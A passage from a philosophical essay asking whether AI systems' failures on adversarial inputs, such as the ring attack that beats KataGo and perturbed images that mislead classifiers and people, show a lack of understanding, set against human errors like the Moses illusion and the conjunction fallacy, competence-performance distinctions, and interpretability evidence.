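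Song and colleagues add that later models, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, solve many of the standard tests but remain brittle to slight changes in those tests. These models are no longer the newest either.

### Go positions that beat KataGo

An adversary can also look for changes in the target. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (first version 2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program specifically to beat it. Amateurs could easily beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength.

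The program's best-known strategy is to let KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The program then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time and loses every stone in it. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the strategy and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

KataGo receives the board in the usual form and every move is legal, so these inputs are unlike a photograph with added noise. Rotating the board 90 degrees would change only the presentation, because each group would be as safe as before. But adding a white stone beside a black ring changes the target, since it may leave the ring with one fewer empty point next to it and closer to capture.

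Whether a group survives depends on the surrounding stones, and "What would happen to this group if White played here?" is a what-if question about that dependence. KataGo chooses its moves by looking ahead at what would follow from different moves, so it has to handle such questions throughout a game. A wrong answer about a ring is therefore the sort of failure that dependence accounts count against understanding, even though an adversary arranged the position. The rule of capture has no exception for rings, whereas the gas law has exceptions at very high pressures, and a student can't be blamed for not extending it to them.

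This failure still doesn't show that KataGo understands nothing about Go. It judges most positions extremely well, and Woodward requires only that a generalization hold under some interventions. But its failures are concentrated on one topic, like those of the system that gave absurd answers only about borrowing in subtraction. KataGo seems to grasp how a group's safety depends on the surrounding stones for most groups, but only poorly for rings. This weakness would not show up in an average over ordinary games, because such rings rarely arise unless someone tries to create them.

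In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness, including training KataGo on positions of this kind. Some repairs stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring. Apparently, the programs had not learned from training on particular rings how the safety of rings in general depends on the surrounding stones.

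## Experiments that perturb what people are shown

People make mistakes about things they understand, and sometimes somebody has set out to cause those mistakes. If a person keeps her understanding while someone tricks her, resistance to tricks can't be necessary for understanding. We can call this the *parity argument*, because it holds people and machines to the same standard:

1. Some people understand what cats are.
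2. Some inputs engineered to make those people err about cats succeed.
3. Therefore someone can understand what cats are without resisting every engineered input.

An accountant can understand arithmetic and still get an ordinary sum wrong, so understanding cannot require correct answers to every possible input. A critic of machines will therefore narrow the requirement to small changes that leave the right answer clear and are seen under reasonable conditions. We need experiments to find out whether people meet that narrower requirement.

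To test whether adversarial images can fool people, an experiment needs a definition of error under which people can be wrong. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count a label as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original photograph. They assume that their changes are too small to alter what the picture shows. If an adversarial image were defined as one that people and networks label differently, no image could be adversarial for people.

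### Photographs shown for 63 milliseconds

The usual attacks use a network's own weights to compute the best change to a picture, and nobody has a comparable description of a brain. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made pictures to fool ten networks at once, hoping they would also fool people. In front of each network they added a layer that blurred the picture away from the centre, as the eye does. In the main test, the changes went up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, enough for people to notice on a screen.

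Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flickering patterns that interfere with further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Some photographs were unaltered, some carried a pattern that pushed networks towards the wrong label, and others carried the same pattern upside down. The inverted pattern changes the pixels just as much but hardly affects networks, so it shows how many errors a messier picture causes by itself.

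People made more errors when the pattern was upright than when it was inverted. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright pattern than with the inverted one. By comparison, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to build them.

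In another test, the changes were slightly larger (up to 40 steps) and neither label was right. For example, participants might have to label a picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after the experimenters had altered it towards "dog". They chose the targeted label more than half the time, so the alteration influenced their choices and didn't just make the picture harder to see. The bias was statistically significant among fast answers but not among slow ones.

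People who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Connections that carry signals backwards and sideways in the brain may correct a first impression, which would make people more robust than networks. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures, which attacks on networks without such connections don't find. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

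More time may not remove the effect completely, either. When Veerabadran and colleagues let about 50 people classify cats and dogs without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial pattern and 8.9% with the control. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern may simply have covered important parts of some animals.

These results only weakly support the second step of the parity argument. A critic can fairly say that a 63-millisecond glimpse isn't a reasonable test condition, just as whispering through a closed door isn't a reasonable way to test whether someone understands French.

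### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) gave people unlimited time but a different task. They showed them pictures that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's answer. The first of eight experiments used 48 odd patterns that a network had classified with high confidence as things such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants chose between the network's label and a random alternative, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

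In an experiment with all 48 labels on offer, Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out how little it took to count as agreeing. Anyone who matched the machine on two of the 48 pictures counted, as did half of those who matched it on one. Suppose a blindfolded person picks a label at random each time. The probability of no matches is $(47/48)^{48}\approx 0.364$, and the probability of exactly one is about 0.372, which leaves 0.264 for two or more. The method would therefore count

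$$0.264+\tfrac12\times 0.372\approx 0.45,$$

or 45% of blindfolded people, as agreeing with the machine. Average agreement gives a clearer picture:

| Task | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first choice or its second | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
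| Altered three-dimensional objects | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, the rival labels shared some obvious feature with the picture. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the rivals were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the rivals were random. The network had been over 99% confident with 1,000 labels to choose from. In another experiment, people did no better than chance with pictures resembling television static. Participants seem to have guessed from colour and shape, which worked only when the other labels fit the picture poorly.

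Even high agreement would have done little for the parity argument, because people can guess a machine's mistake without making it. In the digits task, people had to say which *other* digit the machine had read, and they could do so while still seeing what the digit was. Zhou and Firestone make a related distinction. A cloud can look like a dog without looking like it *is* a dog, but the output of a classifier that has to pick a label can't reflect the difference. Their results suggest that some machine errors are less alien than they seem, but don't show that people make the same errors.

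### Small shifts in choice with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for an influence on people too weak to change what they thought a picture showed. In three experiments with about 390 participants each, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered to make networks lean towards "cat" and the other towards something else, and participants had to say which looked more like a cat.

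They leaned the way the networks did. With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, people chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, and the bias grew with larger changes. A network that hadn't helped to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. To compare the two figures, suppose that the alteration decides a share $s$ of choices and that the rest are coin tosses. Then

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=0.52,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=0.04.$$

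On this simple model, the alteration decides 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's. (Inattentive participants would make the human figure too low, but probably not by enough to close the gap.)

The finding rules out the idea that people are simply blind to such patterns. But both pictures showed omelettes, so neither answer was wrong. When participants had to classify single pictures directly, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. The critic's narrower requirement concerns errors, so these experiments don't refute it.

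### Alterations that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much stronger effects using networks trained on adversarial pictures, which resist attacks better than ordinary ones. They computed changes that would fool these networks and showed the altered pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. The participants chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

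The experimenters limited the total distance between the original and altered pictures to 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people recognising objects. At that limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the experimenters aimed the changes at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

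The effect was nearly the same whether people saw the picture for 100 milliseconds or 800, so it isn't confined to the briefest glimpses. But 800 milliseconds is still less than a second, and the changes weren't tiny. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 numbers, a distance of 30 alters each by about 0.08, or 20 brightness steps. That is about 130 times the distance of 0.23 calculated earlier for a network's nearest error. Even the attack-resistant networks needed changes only about half as large as people did for the same disruption.

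Those comparisons probably overstate people's robustness, however. Gaziv and colleagues stress that they can't compute an attack from the wiring of the human visual system and have to use networks as imperfect stand-ins. Their figures are therefore lower bounds on how easily a small change could mislead us. A picture built for one person's brain might mislead that person with a much smaller change, though nobody knows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a modest step in that direction, in which researchers tuned networks to individual participants' answers and used them to make pictures meant to steer those participants' choices. The tuning improved the networks' predictions by only about 2%.

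People's apparent immunity to the faintest changes may also have little to do with what they understand. Zhou and Firestone suggest that our eyes can't detect some of them. The noise in the famous panda picture is smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary image file can't store it. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, which people notice but ignore.

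Gaziv's participants may not have made mistakes at all. The experimenters counted "bird" as an error if the original photograph showed a dog. But if enough small changes make a picture of a dog look like a bird to everyone, it is odd to insist that it still shows a dog. If a painter made the same changes with a brush, we would say that she had painted a bird over the dog. *L-WISE* (2024) gives some support to this reading. It did the reverse, using an attack-resistant network to make photographs *easier* for people to recognise. Apparently, such networks can add or remove features that people rely on.

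The same doubt can arise about much smaller changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports, as a preliminary observation, that some changes of at most 8 brightness steps altered both what people saw and the network's answer. Most observers took one altered picture of a house for a road. The usual benchmarks would record this as a successful attack on the network, even though its answer matched that of most observers.

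This exposes a problem with using pictures to test the parity argument. For pictures, the right answer is more or less whatever unhurried people say. If they still see a dog, they haven't been fooled, and if they all see a bird, hardly anyone is left to judge them wrong. So people who take their time almost automatically meet the critic's requirement, and their success tells us little about understanding. A fairer test needs questions whose right answers don't depend on human perception.

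### Moses and Linda

Questions in words can provide such a test. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the *Moses illusion*, in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson introduced the question in 1981 and found that about 80% of people fell for it, even though they knew the story and had been warned that some questions might contain a mistake. When Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit (1991) explicitly told people to look for distorted questions, people still missed many of them.

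This question is close to an adversarial input for people. Somebody chose the wording to cause a particular error, and the right response is clear to a competent judge, who may be the same person who made the error, a minute later. The question works because Moses resembles Noah in the relevant respects, and people notice the wrong name if it is Richard Nixon instead.

The swapped name also changes the target, in the sense that matters for dependence accounts, because whether "two" is a good answer depends on who the question says took the animals. Someone who overlooks the name has missed a change that should have altered their answer, much as a language model does when it overlooks that a bag of popcorn is transparent. It would still be absurd to conclude that these people don't understand the story of the Ark, even though we might have expected this kind of failure to count more heavily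 against understanding than a failure caused by noise.

The *conjunction fallacy* involves a different kind of trap. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of the students they asked chose the second. But if $T$ is that she is a bank teller and $F$ that she is active in the movement, then

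$$P(T\text{ and }F)=P(T)\,P(F\mid T)\le P(T).$$

If 5 women in 100 like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 are feminist bank tellers. The description of Linda can't change this, so it is like an irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem, although it is far more tempting to use.

Showing people the correct argument helped less than rewording the question. Tversky and Kahneman gave another group two arguments, one of which explained that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. About 65% found the other, invalid argument more convincing. In a similar problem about heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of asking for percentages.

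Some people may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer could be right. But the better performance with counts suggests that many people can compare the two groups correctly and don't think to do so. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that we don't usually take the fallacy to show that people can't judge such probabilities.

These cases support the second step of the parity argument much better than the pictures do. The participants weren't rushed or looking at flashed images, and the right answer doesn't depend on how things look to them. If understanding a story required getting every clearly worded question about it right, most people who know the story of the Ark wouldn't understand it. A critic can still insist on a worst-case requirement for doctored photographs alone, but must then explain why understanding should require perfection only there.

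### A requirement to recover

A more promising reply is that people's errors tend not to last. Most people recognise Elsayed's altered cat when they see it for longer, and anyone who knows the story will notice the mistake in the Moses question once they are asked "Who built the Ark?" The critic can therefore require that someone who understands be able to recover from being fooled, rather than never be fooled.

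To make this precise, we need a stated set of questions, including engineered ones, and a stated form of help. The help might be more time, a second look, or a prompt such as "Check the question again." Let $y$ be the right answer, $a_0$ the first answer and $a_1$ the answer after the help. The *recovery condition* says that someone understands a subject only if both of these probabilities are high:

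$$R=P(a_1=y\mid a_0\neq y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad K=P(a_1=y\mid a_0=y).$$

$R$ is the share of errors that she corrects, and $K$ is the share of right answers that she keeps. Without $K$, the condition would be too easy to meet. Someone who changes her mind whenever anyone questions her would correct every error on a set of yes-or-no questions ($R=1$), but she would also abandon every right answer ($K=0$). For the same reason, the help has to be identical whether or not the first answer was right, since "That's wrong" reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question. The help also mustn't contain new information about the subject. A child who has never heard of Noah can correct her answer once someone tells her about him, but she has done so by learning the story rather than by recovering.

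The condition requires high probabilities, not certainty. If it required recovery from every error, the parity argument would apply to it too, because most of Tversky and Kahneman's students held on to the invalid argument after reading the valid one, though they could presumably still tell that there are at least as many dogs as brown dogs. So the critic gives up the worst-case requirement twice, first by allowing errors and then by allowing some of them to persist after correction.

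Several accounts of understanding could adopt the condition fairly easily. Hills already requires that a person be able to follow someone else's explanation, and her "right sort of circumstances" could include time for a second thought. Wilkenfeld's experienced logician illustrates recovery well because she can rebuild a forgotten step of a proof, while a student who memorised the proof cannot. Harding and Sharadin could treat the extra prompt as one of the background conditions under which a model reliably succeeds. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could score the second answer instead of the first, though they would need to specify which prompts examiners may use.

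For Grimm, and for model-based accounts, recovery makes more sense as evidence of understanding. A person who corrects herself without new information shows that she had the grasp, or the internal model, all along. Failure to recover is weaker evidence that she lacked it. An expert may defend a slip out of pride, and we wouldn't say that she therefore lacks understanding. If we require her to be able to recover when nothing such as pride interferes, we have to say what counts as interference, and the difficulty about normal conditions returns.

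Applied to machines, the condition would distinguish between failures that count the same under a worst-case measure. Language models lost accuracy when Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, and telling the models to ignore irrelevant information restored some of it, which looks like recovery. More time doesn't help an ordinary image classifier, because it gives the same answer to the same file every time it runs. The closest equivalent to a second look is running it on a slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copy. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, this usually undid attacks designed to fool only one network, but rarely undid a standard attack.

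## Inferring a lack of understanding from a failure

The Moses question and the Linda problem suggest that someone can understand a subject without resisting every input designed to mislead them. A failure may still be a reason to doubt that a system understands, and many critics of machines need only this evidential claim. How good a reason it is depends on what else could have caused the failure.

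### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues call this way of arguing the *robustness strategy*. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests, so the tutor concludes that she has learned arithmetic. He then finds that she does no better than chance on other instructors' tests. This would be hard to explain if she understood arithmetic, so he looks for other explanations of her good marks. She may have cheated, or he may have reused his questions often enough for her to memorise the answers.

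For a language model, the inference has three steps:

1. If a model has some capacity, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues agree that we can learn something about a model's capacities from the strategy, but they raise four objections to how people use it. None of the objections is specifically about adversarial inputs, and some work better than others when applied to them.

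One objection is that a failure may have another explanation, at least as good, that is compatible with understanding. This objection works when an attack exploits a blind spot peculiar to one network, but not when it alters patterns the network also uses for ordinary photographs. In the second case, the patterns explain the network's successes as well as its failure, perhaps without reference to understanding.

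People make systematic mistakes too, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. Besides the conjunction fallacy and the Moses illusion, Grzankowski and colleagues mention a memory experiment in which people study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later report confidently, but wrongly, that "sleep" was on the list. They compare this to language models stating plausible falsehoods as facts. They also discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on the son says, "That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models gave this answer even in versions where the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was described as a man. Grzankowski and colleagues think that the models, like people who hear the Moses question, connected the question too quickly with a familiar answer.

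Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of human competence, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that this habit threatens comparisons between people and deep networks. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of a critic who expects near-perfect grammar from a language model but overlooks people's grammatical slips. Pointing out that people make mistakes too is a good defence of a model tricked by misleading wording, but a weaker defence of one fooled by faint noise in photographs, because people who take their time generally aren't fooled by it. Such an odd error need not reflect a deep failure, but nobody can point to a person who makes the same error and plainly understands.

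The third objection concerns memorised answers. Critics would ideally show that the test questions were in a model's training data, but companies rarely publish that data. The usual remedy is to write new questions, and Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is unclear how new they have to be. If the experimenter only changes the characters' names in a well-known puzzle, a model may still answer from memory. This objection hardly affects adversarial inputs, because attackers usually make them after training.

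However, faint noise is a poor test for memorising. Suppose a system stores a million photographs, all at least 130 units apart, and gives any new picture the label of the closest stored photograph. If an attacker moves a stored photograph by less than 65 units, the result is still closer to the original than to any other stored photograph, so the label can't change. This system only memorises, yet on its stored photographs it withstands changes hundreds of times larger than the 0.23 in the earlier noise calculation.

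The last objection is that people can define a capacity more or less finely. For example, most people feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, whereas on a very coarse definition even a chess computer might have some. This objection is the most serious for adversarial inputs. Step 1 covers only tasks for which the capacity is enough. If the capacity is recognising pandas in the sort of photographs people take, it may not be enough for doctored photographs, in which case a failure on those doesn't satisfy step 2. If it is recognising pandas wherever a person could see one, the failure does satisfy step 2, but only because the critic has included resistance to attacks in the definition of the capacity. The robustness strategy therefore can't replace an account of what the capacity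 is.

### Competence and performance

The objection about rival explanations draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". She may also lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because her memory is limited, although she knows how such clauses work. But if she can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, it may be because she doesn't know the language.

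Firestone shows how psychologists have used the distinction to study infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they also have poor control of their hands, so researchers used a test that required no grip. Infants watched puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air, and they looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that the infants knew about gravity all along.

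The stock example for language models is counting the letters in a word. Models have often miscounted the three r's in "strawberry". As Grzankowski and colleagues explain, a language model receives text in chunks called *tokens*, and "strawberry" might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives each token as a single unit, so the input doesn't directly show that "berry" contains two r's. They compare the failure to a limitation of perception. A person who had heard the word but never seen it written would be in a similar position. Asking the question because you expect the model to get it wrong is a very simple adversarial attack, since the answer is clear to anyone who can spell.

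Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, coin the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that failing a test of a competence always shows a lack of that competence. To avoid crediting machines with knowledge, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of *auxiliary factor* that can impair a model's performance.

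A model may fail a test because the test demands an ability beyond the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of finding out whether a language model is sensitive to grammar: asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, and checking which sentence it gives the higher probability. Checking the probabilities often gave better results, since a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

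A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation, like a student who can't solve a problem in her head but can do it on paper. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as they choose. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something, left blank, was too big. The model favoured "jars" for the blank after a few steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

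Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a network that, like Freeborn's, learned modular addition. The network developed a general method while its memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums. It did better on new sums once later training had removed the memorised answers.

### Testable excuses

Critics ought to be suspicious of the phrase "under ideal conditions", because a model's defender can always say that the conditions weren't ideal, and then no failure could count against the model. The same difficulty arose when we tried to say which conditions are normal for an ability. Millière has a related doubt about whether the distinction applies to language models at all. Many human failures come from temporary causes that experimenters can control for, such as distraction. He thinks the closest counterparts in a model are circuits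 that compete to influence its output, and grammatical features that the model represents wrongly until a researcher intervenes.

Excuses of this kind can fail, as one did for a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't start speaking English, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. If so, they should do much better with their hands, so researchers raised Nim in a human household and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone says that this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

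An excuse for a failure is testable if it names the interfering factor and implies that removing that factor, without teaching the system the ability in question, will make the failure disappear. The tokenization excuse is testable in this way. If a user types "s t r a w b e r r y", the model should receive each letter separately, and a model that can count should give the right answer. Such a model should also have no special trouble counting the items on a shopping list. If the model still miscounts the separated letters, tokenization no longer explains the failure, and we should question whether the model can count.

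A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models solve letter analogies about as well as people do. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the altered problems require counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a computer program. Experimenters can test this by giving a model such a program. But the reply works only if counting letters isn't part of solving the analogy. Millière and Rathkopf regard counting as an extra demand, which people also face but handle more easily.

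Millière and Rathkopf count a cause of failure as auxiliary if it lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes, which is close to the earlier test for an internal mask. By this criterion, an irrelevant sentence that diverts a model from a calculation it can otherwise do is probably an auxiliary factor. An attack on the patterns a network ordinarily uses to tell cats from dogs is not, because those patterns produce its successes. They say the most direct way to tell whether a factor is auxiliary is to look inside the model.

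### How much one failure should change our minds

In practice, we often don't know whether a failure had an auxiliary cause. We can still say how much it should lower our confidence if we can estimate how probable it was with and without understanding. Let $U$ be the claim that the system understands and $F$ the failure. Bayes's theorem gives

$$\frac{P(U\mid F)}{P(\text{not }U\mid F)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(F\mid U)}{P(F\mid \text{not }U)}.$$

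If the failure is as likely with understanding as without it, the last fraction is 1 and our confidence shouldn't change at all.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose we are 80% confident that a model understands fractions, so the odds are 4 to 1. If it does, it gets 1% of questions wrong. If it doesn't, and has merely picked up some tricks, it gets 20% wrong. We then learn one of three things:

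| What we learn | Probability if it understands | Probability if it doesn't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It got one randomly chosen question wrong | 1% | 20% | 17% |
| Someone tried 1,000 random questions and found at least one error | 99.996% | Practically 100% | 80% |
| Someone tried 1,000 random questions and found exactly 10 errors | 13% | Practically 0 | Practically 100% |

In the first row, the odds fall from 4 to $4\times\tfrac{1}{20}=0.2$, which is a probability of about 17%. In the second, the odds barely change, because a search that long would almost certainly find an error whether or not the model understands. In the third, ten errors are what we would expect if the model understands, so a critic's report of them is overwhelming evidence that it does, at least if the two possibilities we started with are the only ones.

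Attacks on image classifiers are more efficient than random questioning, because the attacker can use the network's own weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such an attack succeeds against 99% of networks that don't understand what pandas look like. How much a successful attack should lower our confidence depends on how often it would also succeed against systems that do understand. If it would succeed against 10% of them, our confidence should fall from 80% to about 29%. If it would succeed against 95%, our confidence should fall only to about 79%. In that case, resisting the attack would be much more informative than failing, because it would raise our confidence to about 95%.

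Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. People are the only uncontroversial examples of systems that understand what pandas look like, and researchers can't attack a brain as directly as they attack a network. A critic who treats a network's error on a doctored photograph as strong evidence that it lacks understanding is therefore assuming, without a test, that people would withstand equally direct attacks.

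What we can infer from other failures depends less on that unknown number. We would expect BERT's collapse on the altered test if it had been relying on words such as "not", and we would be very surprised by it if BERT had been following the arguments.

### Mechanisms inside language models

Evidence from inside a system can also help us decide how to interpret its failures. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding involves grasping connections, and look for mechanisms that make such connections. They distinguish three levels:

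- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things with facts about them, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them.

Their main example of the conceptual level comes from work by Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that appears when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, whether through its name, indirect descriptions, text in several languages or photographs. The pattern reaches its highest levels only for that bridge, so it doesn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general. To check that the pattern affects what the model writes, they forced it to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical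 form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This is evidence of some robustness to presentation, since one internal pattern responds to the bridge in many forms. The pattern could also help researchers diagnose a failure. If an irrelevant sentence leads a model to give the wrong city for the bridge, they could check whether the pattern was still active. If it was, the model had represented the bridge and something went wrong later, which looks more like a slip. If it was not, the sentence had stopped the model from representing what the question was about.

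Beckmann and Queloz think that a model can have mechanisms for understanding alongside memorised passages and shallow rules of thumb, and can use several of them at once. This fits Freeborn's idea that networks have fragmented understanding. This mix also limits what we can infer from an error, because the question may have triggered a shallow rule in a model that answers similar questions by a better method. Similarly, finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't show that it produced any particular correct answer.

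Methods for looking inside a model also have robustness problems. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) describes an experiment in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true. The probes did well until they were tested on negated versions of the statements, where some did worse than chance. They had probably been detecting something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples. This experiment applies the robustness strategy to the probes, and the test seems fair, because negating a statement changes whether it is true and so should change the output of a probe for truth.

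### Heuristics and robust performance

Yetman asks whether language models ever use internal representations, which stand in for features of the world or of a text, or only look up stored responses. He suggests that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. By "robust" he means insensitive to minor disturbances, including possible ones the system never encounters.

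Yetman argues that no behaviour could settle whether a system has a representation, so failing under a minor disturbance doesn't show that it lacks one. In his example, Maha is driving home by a route she has memorised when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school. She could get there by using a map, on her phone or in her head, but also by trying every road, or by habitually turning right and being lucky in the layout of the streets. She could also have an excellent map and fail to get there because a road was closed.

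An inner map can even help to produce failures. Someone who always holds her map of Toronto upside down will make consistent wrong turns, and a friend who studied them could work out that she was using a map. Similarly, a pattern in a network's errors can be evidence that it has a representation but uses it badly. Errors without such a pattern are more likely to come from an isolated flaw.

Heuristics, or rules of thumb, are a harder case. Yetman discusses a study by Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2019), in which BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It relied partly on the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule works when the sentences are "The lawyer and the doctor left" and "The doctor left", because the first does imply the second. But "The doctor paid the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer paid the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues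 chose sentences for which the rule gives the wrong answer, BERT failed.

Yetman says that it is "too quick" to conclude that heuristics can't explain robust performance because they break down as soon as circumstances change. BERT's rule works on many ordinary sets of sentences, just as always turning right may take Maha to the school from many starting points. How robust a performance is depends on the task and the surroundings. If we want to know how Saul makes friends so easily, it doesn't matter that he can't befriend jellyfish. Likewise, BERT's failures matter little if we only want to explain its high scores on the ordinary sets, but they matter much more if we are using the test to find out whether it understands language.

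This seems right, but a defender of BERT can't dismiss the chosen sentences as jellyfish. Anyone who understands "paid" knows that swapping the lawyer and the doctor changes who has the money. The swap changes the target, unlike faint noise in a photograph.

Yetman's best evidence that models do more than look things up is their performance on new cases. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on records of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They left out a quarter of the possible games. On a test that included the missing games, 99.98% of the model's moves were legal. A model that had only memorised games would have made far more illegal moves, because it would have had no record of the missing games. Yet someone could collect this model's illegal moves, about one in 5,000, and present them as proof that it didn't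 know the rules.

### Right answers for unintended reasons

We can also ask a system to explain its answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 puzzles with coloured grids. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles involve simple ideas such as "inside" or "above", and the models had to state the rule with each answer.

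In one version, the models received each grid as text, with a number for each colour. With access to a programming tool, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles this way, slightly more than the 73% that people had solved from pictures. Beger and colleagues then read the rules behind the correct answers:

| Solver | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|
| o3 | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 27% |
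| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 19% |
| People | About 7% |

In one puzzle, the right answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occurred least often and pick the one with the second-smallest code number. This worked for all the examples and gave the right answer. But the numbers were only labels, so with different numbering the same rule could have picked another colour.

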